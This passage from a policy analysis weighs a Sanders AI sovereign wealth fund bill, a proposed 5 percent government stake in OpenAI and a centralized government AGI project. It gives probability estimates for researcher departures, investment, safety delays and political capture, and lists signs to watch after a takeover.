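Supporters could reply that the tax would affect every large American developer equally, so a researcher would gain nothing by moving from one to another. Many senior researchers are already rich, and some who worry about a race might prefer a company whose directors could legally slow it down. Aramco's engineers stayed when the company changed owners. These points are plausible, so the prediction is only slightly more likely than not to be right.

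#### Investment

The bill would take no cash from the companies, which is the supporters' best point about investment. The harm would come the next time a company sold shares. Suppose Anthropic raised another $80 billion, about as much as it did in November. The fund would have to own half of the company afterward, including half of the new cash. It would gain $40 billion without paying anything, and the existing private shareholders would lose the same amount.

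Companies would try hard to avoid that. There is a 75 percent chance that developers covered by the tax would raise less than half as much from new shares in the two years after it as in the two years before. They would turn instead to loans, cloud contracts and their own revenue. Fast revenue growth is the feature of AI most likely to make this shift harmless, because a developer that can fund its next model from revenue does not need to sell shares.

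The payments to households would put further pressure on investment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) puts them at more than $1,000 a person, or about $350 billion a year. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because private shareholders own the other half of the shares and would receive the same dividend on each, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

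OpenAI, which was heading for a $14 billion loss in 2026, has no profit to distribute. Either the commission would press companies to pay out money they would rather invest, as Mexico's treasury did with Pemex, or the payments would fall far short of $1,000 a person. They would probably fall short, with a 75 percent chance of staying below $200 a person in each of the first three years. Sanders's office expects the payments to grow with the companies, and they might, but voters would compare them with the $1,000 figure they had heard.

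#### Safety and political capture

The bill has the most to offer on safety. Sanders says people "must have the ability to slow it down", and directors with a legal right to put safety before profit could do that. There is about an even chance that they would openly delay or restrict at least one release within two years.

Critics can point to the owner's conflict of interest, which grew worse at the American weapons plants because no outside regulator could stop work. The bill would not create a regulator, so any gain would depend on the commission itself. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill bans the fund from rescuing an AI company, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

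The commission is better designed than most of the historical examples. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The president would choose four members from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from a list drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party.

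But the bill does not stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so all seven seats would come open at about the same time, and one president could fill them all. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for neglect or misconduct, a protection that the Supreme Court has weakened elsewhere. The first president from a different party would probably try to remove at least one commissioner early (60 percent likely).

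American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, sees a problem even if the commissioners are honest. Federal law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, but the fund's directors at every AI company would share an owner and a set of goals. Although the bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every director has the same instructions.

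David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). His serious objection was that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sanders would answer that fewer than a dozen executives make these decisions now and publish no votes. He is right about disclosure, but the record supports Sacks on concentration of power, because the fund would hold half the votes at nearly every large American developer, and rival companies have been one of the stronger protections against political abuse.

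### A small stake and a public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens (Brave New Coin, *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence*). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* called the mechanisms vague. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the paper as a starting point rather than a prescription (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026).

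On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values the stake at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each American, and paying out 5 percent of that amount a year would give each of them about $6.

Other developers were supposed to give the government 5 percent stakes too. None had agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, though Anthropic had proposed a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI. OpenAI and the White House had not announced a deal by early December.

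Congress would probably have to act first by creating the fund, choosing an agency to hold the shares, and deciding how the fund could buy, sell and spend, according to American Action Forum's *AI*. The Intel deal needed no new vote on spending because officials used leftover grant money from the Biden years, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains.

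#### What would and would not change

The nearest precedent is the government's stake in Intel, where it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would barely change who owns the company, who manages it or what it decides. Staff departures would not rise noticeably in the first year (90 percent likely), and the company would not find it harder to raise money (85 percent likely).

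The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute rejects such reassurance in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. It argues that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction," especially when the government is also the industry's regulator, customer and military partner.

"Inevitably" is too strong. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies and does not run them. But it invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies in its fund, whereas the American government would regulate nearly every company in its own. The American government's stake in U.S. Steel was worth almost nothing, yet it came with the right to keep a plant open. A similar veto attached to a 5 percent stake in an AI developer would matter far more than the stake itself, and Deutscher notes that officials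 had not said whether they would want one.

#### Whether officials would go easy on OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. That interest would be small. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion, against a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion.

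The political interest would be larger. Trump said of sharing AI profits with the public, "by doing that, they're going to like it better". A president who has told voters they are partners in OpenAI will not want to announce that one of its models is dangerous.

The timing of the 5 percent proposal was also awkward. It became public days after the government delayed GPT-5.6, and in the same week the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that offers shares to officials who can hold back its products is not simply making a gift. Supporters can reply that Altman first raised the idea long before the delay, in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

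If some developers gave shares and others refused, models from those that gave shares would probably be released sooner after officials first saw them (60 percent likely). Checking this fairly would require the date on which each company submitted its model, which the government has not published. Even a clear gap might not be due to favoritism, since companies that give shares may also cooperate better over testing.

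American Action Forum expects a quieter form of favoritism, in which businesses choose an AI supplier for its connections to the White House. If that happened, OpenAI's share of new federal AI contracts would rise in the year after the deal, while its scores relative to rivals on independent tests would stay about the same. This is only a little more likely than not, because officials also have good reasons to buy from several suppliers.

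The diversified fund in the April paper would avoid some of these problems. Its income would depend on thousands of companies that use AI as well as a few that make it, so a delay to one model would hardly affect the fund.

The growth of AI could upset any forecast that assumes the stake is small. Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion in July and about $88 billion after its first day of trading in November. If the industry reached $40 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $2 trillion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would bring in $100 billion. Congress would soon rely on that much money. Officials would have little reason to be lenient for a stake at OpenAI's July value, but leniency might become a serious danger if the stake grew that large.

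### A single government-led project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to ask how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no side on whether it would be wise.

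Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might not need to buy any company. It could use the Defense Production Act to compel developers to accept contracts and to take control of the supply of computing, so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute this use of the Act, especially if the president acts without Congress or the courts.

The project as she describes it has seven safety features, and several deal directly with failures in the historical record.

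- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's own rule called for tests at each doubling, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold one. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI's rule would trigger three rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's would trigger one.
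- **Urgent warnings.** Staff could send them through a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. It cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.
- **Dissent.** Someone else could argue a worried researcher's case, so that the researcher stayed anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it.
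- **Pauses.** Both technical staff and leaders could halt work in an emergency. At formal checkpoints, the project could continue only after showing that the next step was safe.
- **A board.** Congress would give technical experts legal power to approve or block the training of new models.

The other features are audits, research on verifying international agreements, limits on automated research, and a division that would watch foreign rivals and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

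#### Two ways to staff it

The record suggests that staff losses would depend on how the project gets its people. If the companies joined voluntarily and kept employing their staff under contract, the project would resemble Los Alamos, where only about 4 percent of staff left each year after the operator changed. In that case, fewer than 15 percent of senior researchers would leave in the first year (60 percent likely). If the government compelled the companies to join, at least a third would leave or refuse to join (60 percent likely), as nearly all the British staff did in Iran when the government offered them the same pay.

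A supporter of compulsion could reasonably answer that if the project held all the advanced chips in the country, researchers would have nowhere else in the United States to do frontier work, much as engineers at Rolls-Royce had nowhere else in Britain to design large engines. This argument is weaker for foreign nationals, who could go home and whom strict security clearance might exclude anyway.

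#### Money

OpenAI plans to spend about $120 billion a year on computing, which is three fifths of what Congress now oversees for all research and development. A project that absorbed several developers could need more. If it were funded through yearly budgets, it would probably have less computing at the end of its second year than its opening plan called for (75 percent likely).

A single project could save a great deal by avoiding the duplicate training runs of competing companies. Congress could also fund several years at once, or let the project borrow. Wartime legislatures vote large sums quickly, so this prediction could easily be wrong if Congress treated AGI as a war.

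#### Safety

The strongest argument for a single project is that, with no domestic rival, it could pause for months. A private developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which is why Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one its chief executive wants the law to impose on everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may need state help to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights.

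However, the project would exist to beat China, whose models are only months behind. Its board would have more power than the body that advises on the American weapons plants, but it would answer to the same government that wanted to beat China. The Atomic Energy Commission, in a similar position, withheld its own accident estimates for years.

The board would probably not delay any training run by more than a month in the first two years (60 percent likely), and the public would probably learn of the project's first serious accident more than a year after it happened (65 percent). The US Navy's self-policed reactors are the best counterexample, but their crews live beside the reactors and would be exposed to an accident.

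#### Political control

Sacks's warning applies most directly to this proposal. He fears a central government AI with "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" than a central bank's digital currency would have over money. He thinks beating China in the AI race would not be a win if the United States ended up with its own social credit system. The Competitive Enterprise Institute similarly argues that the greatest danger is AI "aligned with political power".

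The record supports them more here than on the other two proposals. Competition was among the better safeguards in past cases, and this project would deliberately remove it. The division that prepared for a power grab by insiders would itself be part of the project. A new president would probably (55 percent) replace most of the board within a year of taking office, as Venezuela's government repeatedly did at its oil company before the purge.

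Supporters can reply that a few private executives will otherwise hold the same power, and that Congress can at least question a public board. This argument is stronger if the alternative is one dominant company than if several developers are still competing, as they are now.

#### What could make the record misleading

Governments that seized oil fields kept most of the income. AI developers have looked different because their value lay in people, who can resign. If automated research continues to improve, chips may matter more than researchers, and a government can seize chips. The project would then be more like an oil company with a very productive field, and the forecast of damage from departures could be much too pessimistic.

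That same change would make political capture worse, since fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order.

### Signs to watch in the first year

Outsiders will not see most of what happens inside a developer after a takeover, but they could check several things using public records, job profiles and outside testers' reports. They would need figures from the year before the takeover for comparison.

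- **Departures of senior researchers.** A doubling of the earlier rate would be a bad sign. It would be worse if several people from one team left together, or if safety researchers went first.
- **Late money for computing.** If training costs keep growing as they have, a budget that arrives even six months late will fall well short of the need.
- **Less outside testing.** Testers may lose access, or keep it and publish less. METR now lists the evidence it could not discuss, so a longer list or the end of its reports would be informative.
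- **Unpublished directives.** Examples would be a model that disappears without a stated reason, or managers who describe instructions that appear in no public order.
- **Early changes to the board.** One new board after a takeover is normal. A second within the year usually means that the first one refused something.
- **Releases that follow the political calendar.** Officials who hurry a model out before an election, or announce its date before the safety tests have finished, have already decided how they want the tests to turn out.
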